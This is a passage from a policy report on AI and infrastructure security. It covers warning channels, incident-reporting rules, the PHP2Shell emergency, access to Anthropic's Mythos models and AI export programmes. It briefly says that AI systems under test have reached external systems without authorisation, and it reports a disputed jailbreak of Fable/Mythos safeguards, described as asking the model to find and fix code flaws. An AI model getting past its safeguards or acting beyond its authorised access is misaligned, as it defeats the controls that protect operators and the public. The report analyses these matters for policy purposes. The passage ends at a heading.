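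The warning can stall anywhere on this route. The plant may be too embarrassed to report the incident, the national team may not know which countries use the product, and the maker may blame the plant's data. Senders also limit who can see a warning, usually with the colour labels of the Traffic Light Protocol. A red warning stays with the people who received it, an amber one may go to their organisation and its clients, and a green one may go to their professional community. A utility outside those groups doesn't get the warning until someone publishes it.

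| Channel | Who takes part | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| EU CSIRTs network | National teams of the 27 EU countries, and CERT-EU, which serves the EU's own institutions | Other countries, companies |
| FIRST, a worldwide association | Several hundred government and company teams | Many poorer countries' teams; Russian and Belarusian teams, which FIRST suspended in 2022 |
| Sector groups, such as WaterISAC and the North American E-ISAC for electricity | Utilities in one industry, mostly in one region | Utilities that haven't joined, most foreign operators, AI developers |
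| UN contact directory | Diplomats and technical officials from more than 100 governments | Companies, and governments that have named nobody |
| Frontier Model Forum | A few leading American AI developers | Governments, utilities, Chinese developers |

The UN opened a directory of contacts in May 2024 so that a government facing a serious cyber incident would know whom to call in another country. The directory would help two agencies that had never dealt with each other, but a government can be listed without promising to share anything.

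None of these channels brings together the utility, the response team and the model developer. G7 leaders discussed sharing information about incidents at their June summit, as Tanner and colleagues note, but no arrangement for doing so seems to have followed. Europe has done more to help countries after a warning arrives. The EU keeps a reserve of private security firms for major incidents, and in June its governments approved Ukraine's inclusion, according to CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (June 2026)* (2026).

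### Who has to report, and how soon?

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium and large operators, to a national team or regulator | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, heavy losses or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report a month later |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, from September 2026 | Makers of connected products, to a national team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | Attackers are exploiting a flaw, or a severe incident affects the product's security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
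| EU AI Act, high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Suppliers, to a national regulator | "Serious and irreversible" disruption of infrastructure; a death; other serious harm | 2 days; 10 days; 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency office | Catastrophic harm, injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, or certain dangerous deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
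| US grid reliability standards | Power companies, to E-ISAC and the federal government | A cyber incident that compromises or disrupts important grid systems | 1 hour |
| US incident reporting act of 2022 | Operators in the 16 infrastructure sectors, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident; a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours, once CISA's final rule is in force |

NIS2 is the most useful of these for AI failures because it also covers incidents with no attacker. An operator whose software fails has the same duty to report as one that has been hacked. In its early warning, the operator must say whether it suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected. The authorities must then inform any other EU country involved, but they have no matching duty towards countries outside the EU.

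American reporting rules vary by sector. A power company has an hour to report a cyber incident and a pipeline company has 24 hours, while water utilities have had no general federal duty to report. Congress meant the 2022 act to fill such gaps, but CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved the target to May 2026. The draft rule covered only water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, which would leave out the system of a city the size of Braham.

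California's SB 53 sets a very high threshold for catastrophic harm, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a few listed causes. The state's emergency office may pass a report to the federal government and state agencies, but the law makes no provision for telling foreign governments.

The AI Act's word "irreversible" is also a problem, because a blackout that ends after an hour would probably not qualify, although a ruined transformer might. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code of practice gives them two days to report infrastructure incidents, but it also uses the word "irreversible". AI systems under test have reached external systems without authorisation, and few of these rules clearly cover such an event if nobody is hurt.

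### What counts as an AI incident?

The OECD proposed common definitions of AI incidents and hazards in 2024. An incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, including harm to people's health, human rights, property, communities or the environment, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

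Under this definition, the attack on the Monterrey water utility was an incident even though the intruder never reached the pumps. *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of news stories, gives the theft of government data as the reason. An AI system wrote that explanation, which isn't the OECD's official view but is a sensible reading of the definition.

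Reporting frameworks would count the same three events differently: the Monterrey attack, an hour-long blackout after a bad AI update, and the same update at a plant where staff catch it in time. The OECD would count two incidents and a hazard. If all three had happened in the EU, NIS2 would probably require two reports, and the operator could report the near miss voluntarily. Probably none would count under the AI Act's infrastructure rule or SB 53. A minister comparing these totals could easily mistake the difference in counting rules for evidence that California's AI was safer than Europe's.

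A common reporting form would help countries more than a combined count of incidents. In 2025 the OECD proposed a form with 29 items, seven of them compulsory for anyone who uses it. The signatories of the Paris declaration also see value in aligning how they classify incidents, according to Government.nl, but they haven't chosen a scheme. For engineers, the most important items are probably the product, its version and how it failed, because another operator can check those against its own equipment.

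### Illustration: a faulty update on three grids

Imagine a Norwegian company whose software works out how much current each power line can safely carry in the day's weather. The software uses an AI model from a Californian developer to read the forecasts. Wind cools a line, so a windy day allows a higher limit. After an update, the model reads kilometres per hour as metres per second. The software then calculates with a wind speed 3.6 times the real one and sets the limits too high. Grid operators in the United States, Germany and Kenya all receive the update at 05:00 UTC.

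| Hours after the update | What happens | Who must be told | Where the warning stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | American night staff notice an impossible limit, switch the software off and email the supplier | Nobody, because there was no attack or outage | The supplier's help desk |
| 4 | A German line overheats and trips, and 60,000 people lose power for an hour | The German cybersecurity agency, by hour 28 | The operator, while it investigates |
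| 8 | German engineers find the wrong limit and report it early | Any other EU country affected | The EU's border |
| 12 | Demand peaks in Nairobi, and the same fault causes a blackout | Kenya's national authorities, within 24 hours | Kenya |
| 14 | The supplier connects the three complaints, withdraws the update and tells the developer | Arguably EU authorities and affected users, under the Cyber Resilience Act | The developer |
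| 48 | The developer confirms the fault, which other companies' products may share | Probably nobody, under SB 53 or the EU code | The developer |

The German operator reported the incident sooner than the law required. If it had waited until its 24-hour deadline, it would have reported 16 hours after the blackout in Kenya. Its early report still did not reach Nairobi, because the German agency had no list of the supplier's customers and no duty to warn a country outside the EU.

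The best warning was the American email at hour 1, but no rule required anyone to pass it on. If the supplier had responded by telling every customer to switch the software off, neither blackout would have happened. A contract could require such a notice, as the joint guidance of December 2025 recommends.

A supplier can act quickly once it understands a problem, but that may still be too late. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw an update with an accidental fault. By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some at airlines and hospitals. Releasing an update to a few customers first would protect the rest better than a warning would.

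### The PHP emergency of October 2026

The channels had a real test in October, over two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. Researchers had found the flaws with AI's help. Both were rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity and let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

A PHP developer saw signs of the problem in 2024, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Nobody then knew how to exploit it, and every fix risked breaking other software or creating new weaknesses. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so the work stalled for months. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. Calif had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to identify one of the flaws,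 according to EconoTimes' *PHP Flaws Prompt Precautionary Shutdowns Across European Public Services* (2026).

For ten weeks the developers worked on a fix under an embargo, an agreement to keep quiet until the fix was ready. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' reference numbers began to circulate online. The PHP team announced the coming fix and brought its release forward a day, to 21 October. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of an attack (Moussouris, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

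That evening, the EU's response team, CERT-EU, told organisations to prepare to install the fix and to consider disconnecting exposed applications from the internet if they could not install it at once. Its *Critical Vulnerabilities in PHP* (2026) acknowledged that no technical details were public. Spain's national team, INCIBE-CERT, had passed on a warning by the next day in *Múltiples vulnerabilidades en PHP* (2026). The American NSA also urged owners to take unpatched systems offline, according to Rijo's *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (2026).

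Many European governments, including those of Germany, France, Belgium, Finland and Denmark, took public sites or services offline over the PHP security flaws. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) also lists the websites of the Port of Rotterdam and numerous Dutch hospitals. The Dutch government switched off DigiD, which people use to log in to public services. PHP released the fix at around 13:40 UTC on 21 October, less than 23 hours after the leak. The European Commission, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Europol and the CSIRTs network issued a joint statement. Most of the same bodies had already issued a joint warning about Microsoft's SharePoint software in July 2025, according to CADE's *EU authorities issue joint warning on SharePoint vulnerabilities and urge immediate action*.

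Chainguard, which supplies ready-made software packages, had received the fix in confidence and published packages containing it more than six hours before the official release. Chief executive Dan Lorenc said attackers were already exploiting the flaws. The PHP Foundation replied that it had found no working public exploit, and *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) argued that the reports Lorenc relied on did not hold up. Amazon later disclosed an attempt to exploit the flaws on its decoy servers on 17 October, three days before the leak, in a post quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). Lorenc's fear was therefore reasonable, but releasing the fix early protected only Chainguard's customers and gave attackers a chance to study it before most of the world could install it.

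Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that attempted attacks multiplied soon after the release. Even so, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* on 30 October that the world had largely averted a wave of website hacks.

In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the shutdowns were an overreaction. The record doesn't show whether they were. The wave of hacks did not appear, perhaps because the shutdowns and quick repairs worked, or perhaps because the flaws were hard to exploit in practice. Given what officials knew on 20 October, a few hours offline was reasonable for most websites.

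The October repair was less complete than it first seemed. In November, PHP fixed seven more critical flaws, including one that the October fix had only partly closed (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw became public two days after the October release and remained unpatched for almost four weeks (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*). PHP no longer fixes versions 8.1 and earlier, so owners of servers running them depend on other suppliers for patches.

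This was an easier test than a power grid would be. PHP has one central team that could write a fix for everyone, and a ministry can take its website offline for an afternoon. A grid operator can't switch off the grid while it waits for a fix, so it needs to know which component to disconnect. That takes a more detailed warning than the one CERT-EU could give.

### Should a warning go out before the fix?

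Attackers can quickly turn a published fix into an attack. In July, they began exploiting a flaw in WordPress, a popular program for building websites, about 90 minutes after its developers released the patch, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). NIS2's first deadline is 24 hours. Temporary advice, such as turning off one feature, is also risky because it suggests where the flaw is. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* and Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, both from companies that protect websites, defend embargoes for similar reasons.

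However, AI weakens embargoes on disclosing software flaws. Lorenc said that after a researcher mentioned a PHP bug that had not yet been announced, his team used a frontier model to find the same flaws that night. "A hint is a disclosure in skilled hands," Moussouris concluded. If several teams using AI can find a flaw within weeks of each other, criminals may find it too, and a long embargo then mostly keeps defenders from learning about it.

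A short embargo still seems right while a flaw is secret and a fix is close. Once the secret leaks or attacks begin, a warning limited to what to disconnect is better than silence. CERT-EU did roughly this, and its warning gave attackers little new information because the reference numbers were already public.

Fear of blame is harder to address by changing the timing of reports. Under NIS2, reporting an incident does not in itself increase an operator's liability, but the facts in the report could still lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. In the United States, a 2015 law protects companies that share information on cyber threats, but Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Aviation has a better model for near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others and removed their names, and the aviation regulator normally waives penalties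 for unintentional violations that people report promptly.

Wider reporting would also bring in many useless reports. The PHP Foundation said that from July to mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A national team that asked every utility to report every odd AI recommendation would need staff to read the reports, and small countries have few people to spare.

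There is much less reason for secrecy after an accident like the one on the three grids, because no attacker is trying to exploit the fault and a warning to "switch off version 4.2" gives criminals little they could use. A supplier that stayed quiet would mainly be protecting its reputation and its position in court, which is a weak reason to let a second country lose power. Governments could require suppliers of AI for essential services to warn all their customers, at home and abroad, as soon as they have good reason to suspect a dangerous fault. They could also prevent a prompt warning from being used as an admission of liability.

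## Who may use the strongest models to defend infrastructure?

The companies that build the strongest AI models mostly decide who may use them to look for software flaws. But in June 2026, the US government overruled one of those companies within hours. By December, power and water companies could apply to Anthropic to use its restricted Mythos models, and US officials helped review applications for the highest level of access. Most utilities would probably gain more if their equipment suppliers used such a model than if they used one themselves, provided someone installed the resulting fixes.

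### The same skill for attack and defence

A model that finds flaws in a pump controller's software can help the manufacturer repair them or help a criminal exploit them. In both cases, the model reads the code, finds a place where unexpected data would crash the program or let an outsider take over, and often writes a small attack to prove that the flaw is real. The manufacturer then writes a fix and sends it to customers, while the criminal looks for a plant that hasn't installed it.

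A developer can therefore do harm by sharing its model too widely or too narrowly. Criminals who get the model will find flaws sooner, but if Siemens can't get it, flaws may stay in Siemens controllers until somebody else finds them.

Safeguards that block dangerous requests don't fully solve the problem, because a request to find and fix flaws in code looks much the same whether it comes from the code's owner or a thief.

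### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its Claude Mythos Preview model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a programme that instead gave the model to selected defenders. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

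The model had already found flaws that people and automated tests had missed for decades. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs some firewalls. The flaw let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it. OpenBSD's developers fixed the flaw before the announcement. Anthropic chose its most impressive examples, so they don't show what a typical finding looks like.

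On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power and water, to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town's water company would not affect that many, but an attack on the firm that makes its controllers might. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

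The expansion came after complaints from abroad. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, recalls foreign diplomats' frustration that the programme had at first included only American participants.

### Why repair lags behind discovery

By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or Anthropic rated high or critical. Some partners were also releasing many more fixes. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many as usual. Outsiders can check little of this, because partners repair their own products privately. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at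 finding flaws.

There is more public information about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic scans it separately and reports flaws to the maintainers, often volunteers, who look after each project. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
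| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some without review | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. That means about 4% of the reported flaws had a known fix, compared with about 12% on Anthropic's count. Some maintainers release fixes without publishing a notice, which may explain part of the difference.

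The first bottleneck is checking the findings. Anthropic said in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it lacked the people to validate them all. The new service sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them, so maintainers have to check them. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor, while nine were still awaiting a decision. According to Anthropic, 94% of reviewed findings are real, but that rate covers only those that outside firms examined, and it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers may never fix.

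Garrity is harsher in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 findings but marked only 15 more as fixed. Attackers had exploited two of the 442 catalogued flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic, and he thinks the danger has been oversold. The low number of exploited flaws could also mean that the programme worked, if maintainers fixed the worst ones before criminals found them.

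His count also leaves out much of Glasswing. The ledger doesn't include flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own software (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). The numbers are good evidence of a backlog in open-source software, but they can't show whether the whole programme has failed.

Some of the listed flaws are in software that essential services use. One is in open62541, which industrial machines use to exchange data, and another is in DHIS2, a health information system used by health ministries in many poorer countries. Once a fix exists, a ministry can install it without access to Mythos. But Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the maintainer releases a fix, even if few people have installed it.

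### The shutdown of June 2026

In June, Anthropic introduced two versions of a newer model: Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. Fable 5 had safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests. The company had just offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

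On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export control. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately. The EU lost its access to Mythos days after the offer.

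An administration official gave the government's reasons for the block in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*. Another company had claimed that it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get round its safeguards, and Anthropic had not paused the release when officials asked. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration was also worried about misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere.

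Anthropic gave a very different account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak was essentially a request for Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, this method uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

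Anthropic said that British and American government testers, among others, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch. None had found a way to unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, though the company expected someone eventually would. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a fair and transparent legal process.

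The government has not published its evidence, so it is hard to tell which account is right. The official referred to a jailbreak of Mythos and Anthropic referred to one affecting Fable, so they may have meant different weaknesses. If Anthropic described the evidence correctly, a worldwide shutdown was disproportionate. A better argument for the shutdown is that it would allow a few weeks to repair government systems, since this doesn't depend on either jailbreak. But the shutdown also took the models away from American defenders who could have used them to make repairs during those weeks.

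Some observers suspected that the order was politically motivated. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought limits on their use in autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Others thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company describes its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it.

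On 26 June the government let a small group of American organisations use Mythos 5. Chatham House describes them as big companies and agencies, while Sobhan calls them cybersecurity firms. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day. Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos because Anthropic was still working with the government to extend access to them.

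According to a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its current and future models, and report malicious activity. He kept the right to reimpose them. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch", Sobhan reported, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the cutoff was another wake-up call. Their concern was also practical, since a German utility that used Fable to sort its security alerts would have lost it overnight because of a dispute it had no part in.

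Anthropic was not the only company affected. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the directive, Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary system for such models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The public may wait longer, because the partners' early access comes after those 30 days. An earlier version of the order reportedly allowed 90 days.

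The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing. It also leaves in place the government's powers under other laws, such as the export control powers that the Commerce Department used on 12 June. Following the voluntary procedure therefore does not guarantee that a developer can keep its model on the market.

The order's clearinghouse for software flaws is a more direct response to the repair backlog. Besides coordinating searches, the Treasury-led body is meant to confirm which flaws are real and decide which to fix first. Coordination could save a lot of work, since by November more than 1,600 entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates.

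The clearinghouse may lack money, since the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for it in its 2027 budget, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Sara Ann Brackett, one of the Atlantic Council's commentators, called the Treasury's role puzzling. The government already runs the National Vulnerability Database, which has too little money and a record backlog, and she feared that another body would add to the confusion. Another commentator, Will LaRivee, was more hopeful and thought the order might lead to common tests and shared channels for reporting flaws internationally.

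China relies more on compulsion. Matt Petit, also writing for the Atlantic Council, says China's internet regulator requires safety evaluations before a model's release, and the government then pushes approved models quickly into industry. This should get defensive tools to Chinese plants faster than a scheme for a few selected partners would. But Petit warns that an error the regulator misses could spread through the whole economy, and that political requirements create blind spots.

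### Trusted partners and the G7

G7 governments also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June. Chatham House gives few details, and no agreed terms are public. In the American order, trusted partners are organisations that get a model early, whereas the G7 seems to have considered choosing countries whose governments and companies could have access.

An agreed list of countries would at least be more predictable than the events of June. Allies could plan around it, and in return the United States could ask them to protect the models from theft. But Chatham House expects such a scheme to increase fears of a security gap between countries with access and those without.

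Choosing by country also fits poorly with how plants buy equipment, because the equipment may come from abroad and usually only the manufacturer can repair its software. A Kenyan water company that runs German controllers would benefit if Germany were on the list, even if Kenya were not. If its controllers came from a country not on the list, Kenya's own membership might help it very little.

### Who has access in December 2026?

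Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for defenders, all of which include recent Mythos models. Defenders have been able to apply for one of these levels since 6 October.

| Level | Main use | Who can apply | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Checking flaws and responding to attacks | Organisations and individuals | Target of two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Target of two weeks, often longer |
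| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | No target; reviewed with the US government |

Anthropic says that Defense Access suits most infrastructure operators. Applicants must prove their identity, describe their security work and meet rules on how staff log in. The programme appears open to foreign organisations, although Anthropic doesn't offer its models in China or Russia. Members of Project Glasswing move to the highest level. Anthropic can withdraw access at its own discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

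Much less is public about foreign governments' access. Britain's AI Security Institute has used Mythos for testing. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that more than 200 companies and governments had access to Mythos Preview in early June, but there is no public list of the governments that have it now. Chatham House presumed in July that the EU would regain its access, and nothing published since confirms that it has.

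Axios found that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and OpenAI was vetting security researchers in a similar way. This gives private companies a great deal of power over who can defend themselves. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be better placed to do such work. That seems right, because a company that sells a model has a commercial interest in who gets it.

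A utility can also get help without using the model itself. Anthropic's rules let an approved security firm use Claude on a customer's behalf, as long as the customer receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. In August the company created a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers, partly to improve the security of critical infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026) covers a programme for defenders of operational technology, in which the company enlisted 11 firms in October.

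The price has also fallen, from $25 for a million tokens of input for Mythos Preview in April to a starting price of $8 for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. For a small utility, finding someone who can use the model is harder than paying for it. Safa Shahwan Edwards of the Atlantic Council makes this point about the American order, which offers small operators tools but no matching investment in training.

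### Three policies, for a utility without access

Suppose a strong new model can find a flaw in the controllers used by a Kenyan water company, but the company has no access to the model. Governments and developers could release the model to everyone, give it first to vetted defenders in any country, or restrict it to one country's citizens and companies.

The table uses invented numbers to compare the results. The controller's manufacturer needs 60 days with the model to find the flaw and release a fix. Attackers with an equally good model need 30 days to find the flaw, or they can work it out from the fix on the day it appears. If access is limited, everyone left out gets an equally good model after 180 days, the short end of Anthropic's June forecast that many rivals would have such models in 6 to 12 months. The utility is exposed from the day attackers can use the flaw until the day it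 installs the fix.

| Policy | Days exposed if installation takes 90 days | Days exposed if it takes 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 120 | 40 |
| Staged release, manufacturer included | 90 | 10 |
| National restriction, manufacturer included | 90 | 10 |
| National restriction, manufacturer left out | 120 | 40 |

In this example, giving the manufacturer a head start shortens the utility's exposure by 30 days, while faster installation shortens it by 80. If a national restriction excludes the manufacturer, the danger starts six months later but lasts just as long. The delay still helps if the utility uses it to disconnect the controller from the internet.

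Open release has advantages that the table leaves out. The Kenyan company could use the model itself or hire a local firm to do so. If the model were open-weight, no foreign government could switch off the company's copy. But criminals would get the model on the same day, and they would probably use it better than a small utility's staff. Fable 5 was an attempt at a compromise, released generally but with limits on hacking. The utility could use it for ordinary security work, but the limits can also block legitimate defenders.

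Staged release works well for the Kenyan company if the makers of its controllers, operating systems and network equipment all qualify, wherever they are based, but badly if the developer picks mainly large American firms, as happened at the start of Glasswing. A utility can't easily find out whether its suppliers have access, so Kenya's national incident response team would be a useful member of any scheme. The team could check the products that Kenyan utilities use most and pass on interim advice before a fix is ready.

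The main argument for national restriction is that a government can't control a model once foreigners have it, and the most capable hackers abroad work for rival states. A short restriction might also give the country imposing it time to repair its most important systems. But national restriction is usually the worst policy for the Kenyan company. The company loses direct access, its foreign suppliers may lose theirs, and it has no say in when the restriction ends. Kerry, a former acting US commerce secretary, argues that treating allies as adversaries also drives them to seek alternatives to American AI.

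Any head start from restricted access is short. By November, Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards, outscored the restricted Mythos 5.1 on two of the company's hacking tests when testers turned the safeguards off. Rival states can also use open-weight models.

Staged release seems the best of the three policies while only a few developers have such models, as long as suppliers and response teams in every friendly country can qualify on the same terms. It becomes less useful once attackers have equally good models. By then the Kenyan company will need to have installed the fixes in its controllers, and most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November still had no fix.

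## On what terms is AI supplied to other countries?

The US government promotes packages of American AI technology abroad but can later restrict the chips and models in them. China's developers give away many of their models, but in October 2026 their government proposed controls on exporting some AI technology. Neither government has publicly promised foreign utilities that supply will continue during a political dispute. A utility therefore has to protect itself through its contracts, its choice of model and its ability to run the plant without AI.

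### What the buyer depends on

Suppose a Kenyan water company buys software that recommends chlorine doses. The software sends sensor readings to an AI model, which runs on chips in a data centre, perhaps in another country. The company has a contract with the software seller and may not know who supplies the rest.

| Layer | What the buyer gets | If the supplier stops |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train or run models | Installed chips keep working, but spares and updates may end |
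| Data centre | A building with power, cooling and network links | Another operator has to take over, or the computers go off |
| Cloud service | Rented computing | Service can end at once |
| Closed model | Access to a model on the developer's computers | Access can end at once |
| Open-weight model | A copy of the model | The copy keeps working, without new versions |
| Application | Software for one job, such as dosing | Depends on the licence and on every layer beneath it |

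A ban on chip exports mostly limits what a country can build in future, whereas cutting off a closed model stops work already under way, as users of Anthropic's Fable 5 found in June 2026.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the programme on 23 July 2025 through the *Executive Order on Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The order aims to spread American technology and standards and to reduce other countries' reliance on AI from adversaries. Each package must cover hardware and cloud services, data, models, cybersecurity, and applications for fields such as health or farming.

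Groups of companies apply without needing a buyer, and officials then offer the approved packages to foreign governments and firms. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets these main conditions:

- The lead company must be American.
- At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, although officials can accept less.
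- Americans must own at least 51% of the company that owns the model. For an open-weight model, an American-owned company can deploy and support it instead, unless the developer is from a "country of concern" such as China.
- No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a country of concern or controlled from one.
- The group must describe its security measures and the standards they meet, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework.

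In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply the main hardware or the model, but only for a package sold in its own country.

These conditions mostly concern who supplies the technology. The Kenyan company would also want to know whether the model works when a river floods, whether the supplier will warn it of faults, and how much notice it will get before support ends. The call for proposals requires no commitments on any of this. Proposals can also leave out staff training and the electricity or fibre links a system needs, so the buyer has to raise them in its own contract.

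Approved groups can get diplomatic help, faster reviews of export licences and referrals for government loans or insurance, but they aren't guaranteed a licence. Officials had received 78 applications by July, three times as many as they expected, and worried that they had too few staff, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups. It now calls the scheme the American SI (super intelligence) Exports Program. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that applications for single deals that don't cover every layer opened on 30 November.

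No sale of an approved package was publicly known by early December. The largest known deals are for chip exports to the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to state-backed companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting conditions. A year later it agreed to allow exports worth tens of billions of dollars to Qatar, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026).

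Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. A rich Gulf state, for example, would probably buy American chips without Washington's help. A sale to a country that was about to choose a Chinese system would be a better sign of success. The programme's call for proposals does favour such markets.

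The June shutdown made the packages harder to sell. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said it showed that the programme's strategy no longer mattered to decision-makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer thought the shutdown could be a one-off, but said that companies would have to plan for losing a layer of their package. A State Department representative replied that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive" (The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026)). The two aims are compatible, but buyers need to know beforehand what the US government might block. The large number of applications shows that sellers stayed interested, but a utility that buys a package could still lose its model overnight.

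### The November 2026 chip rule

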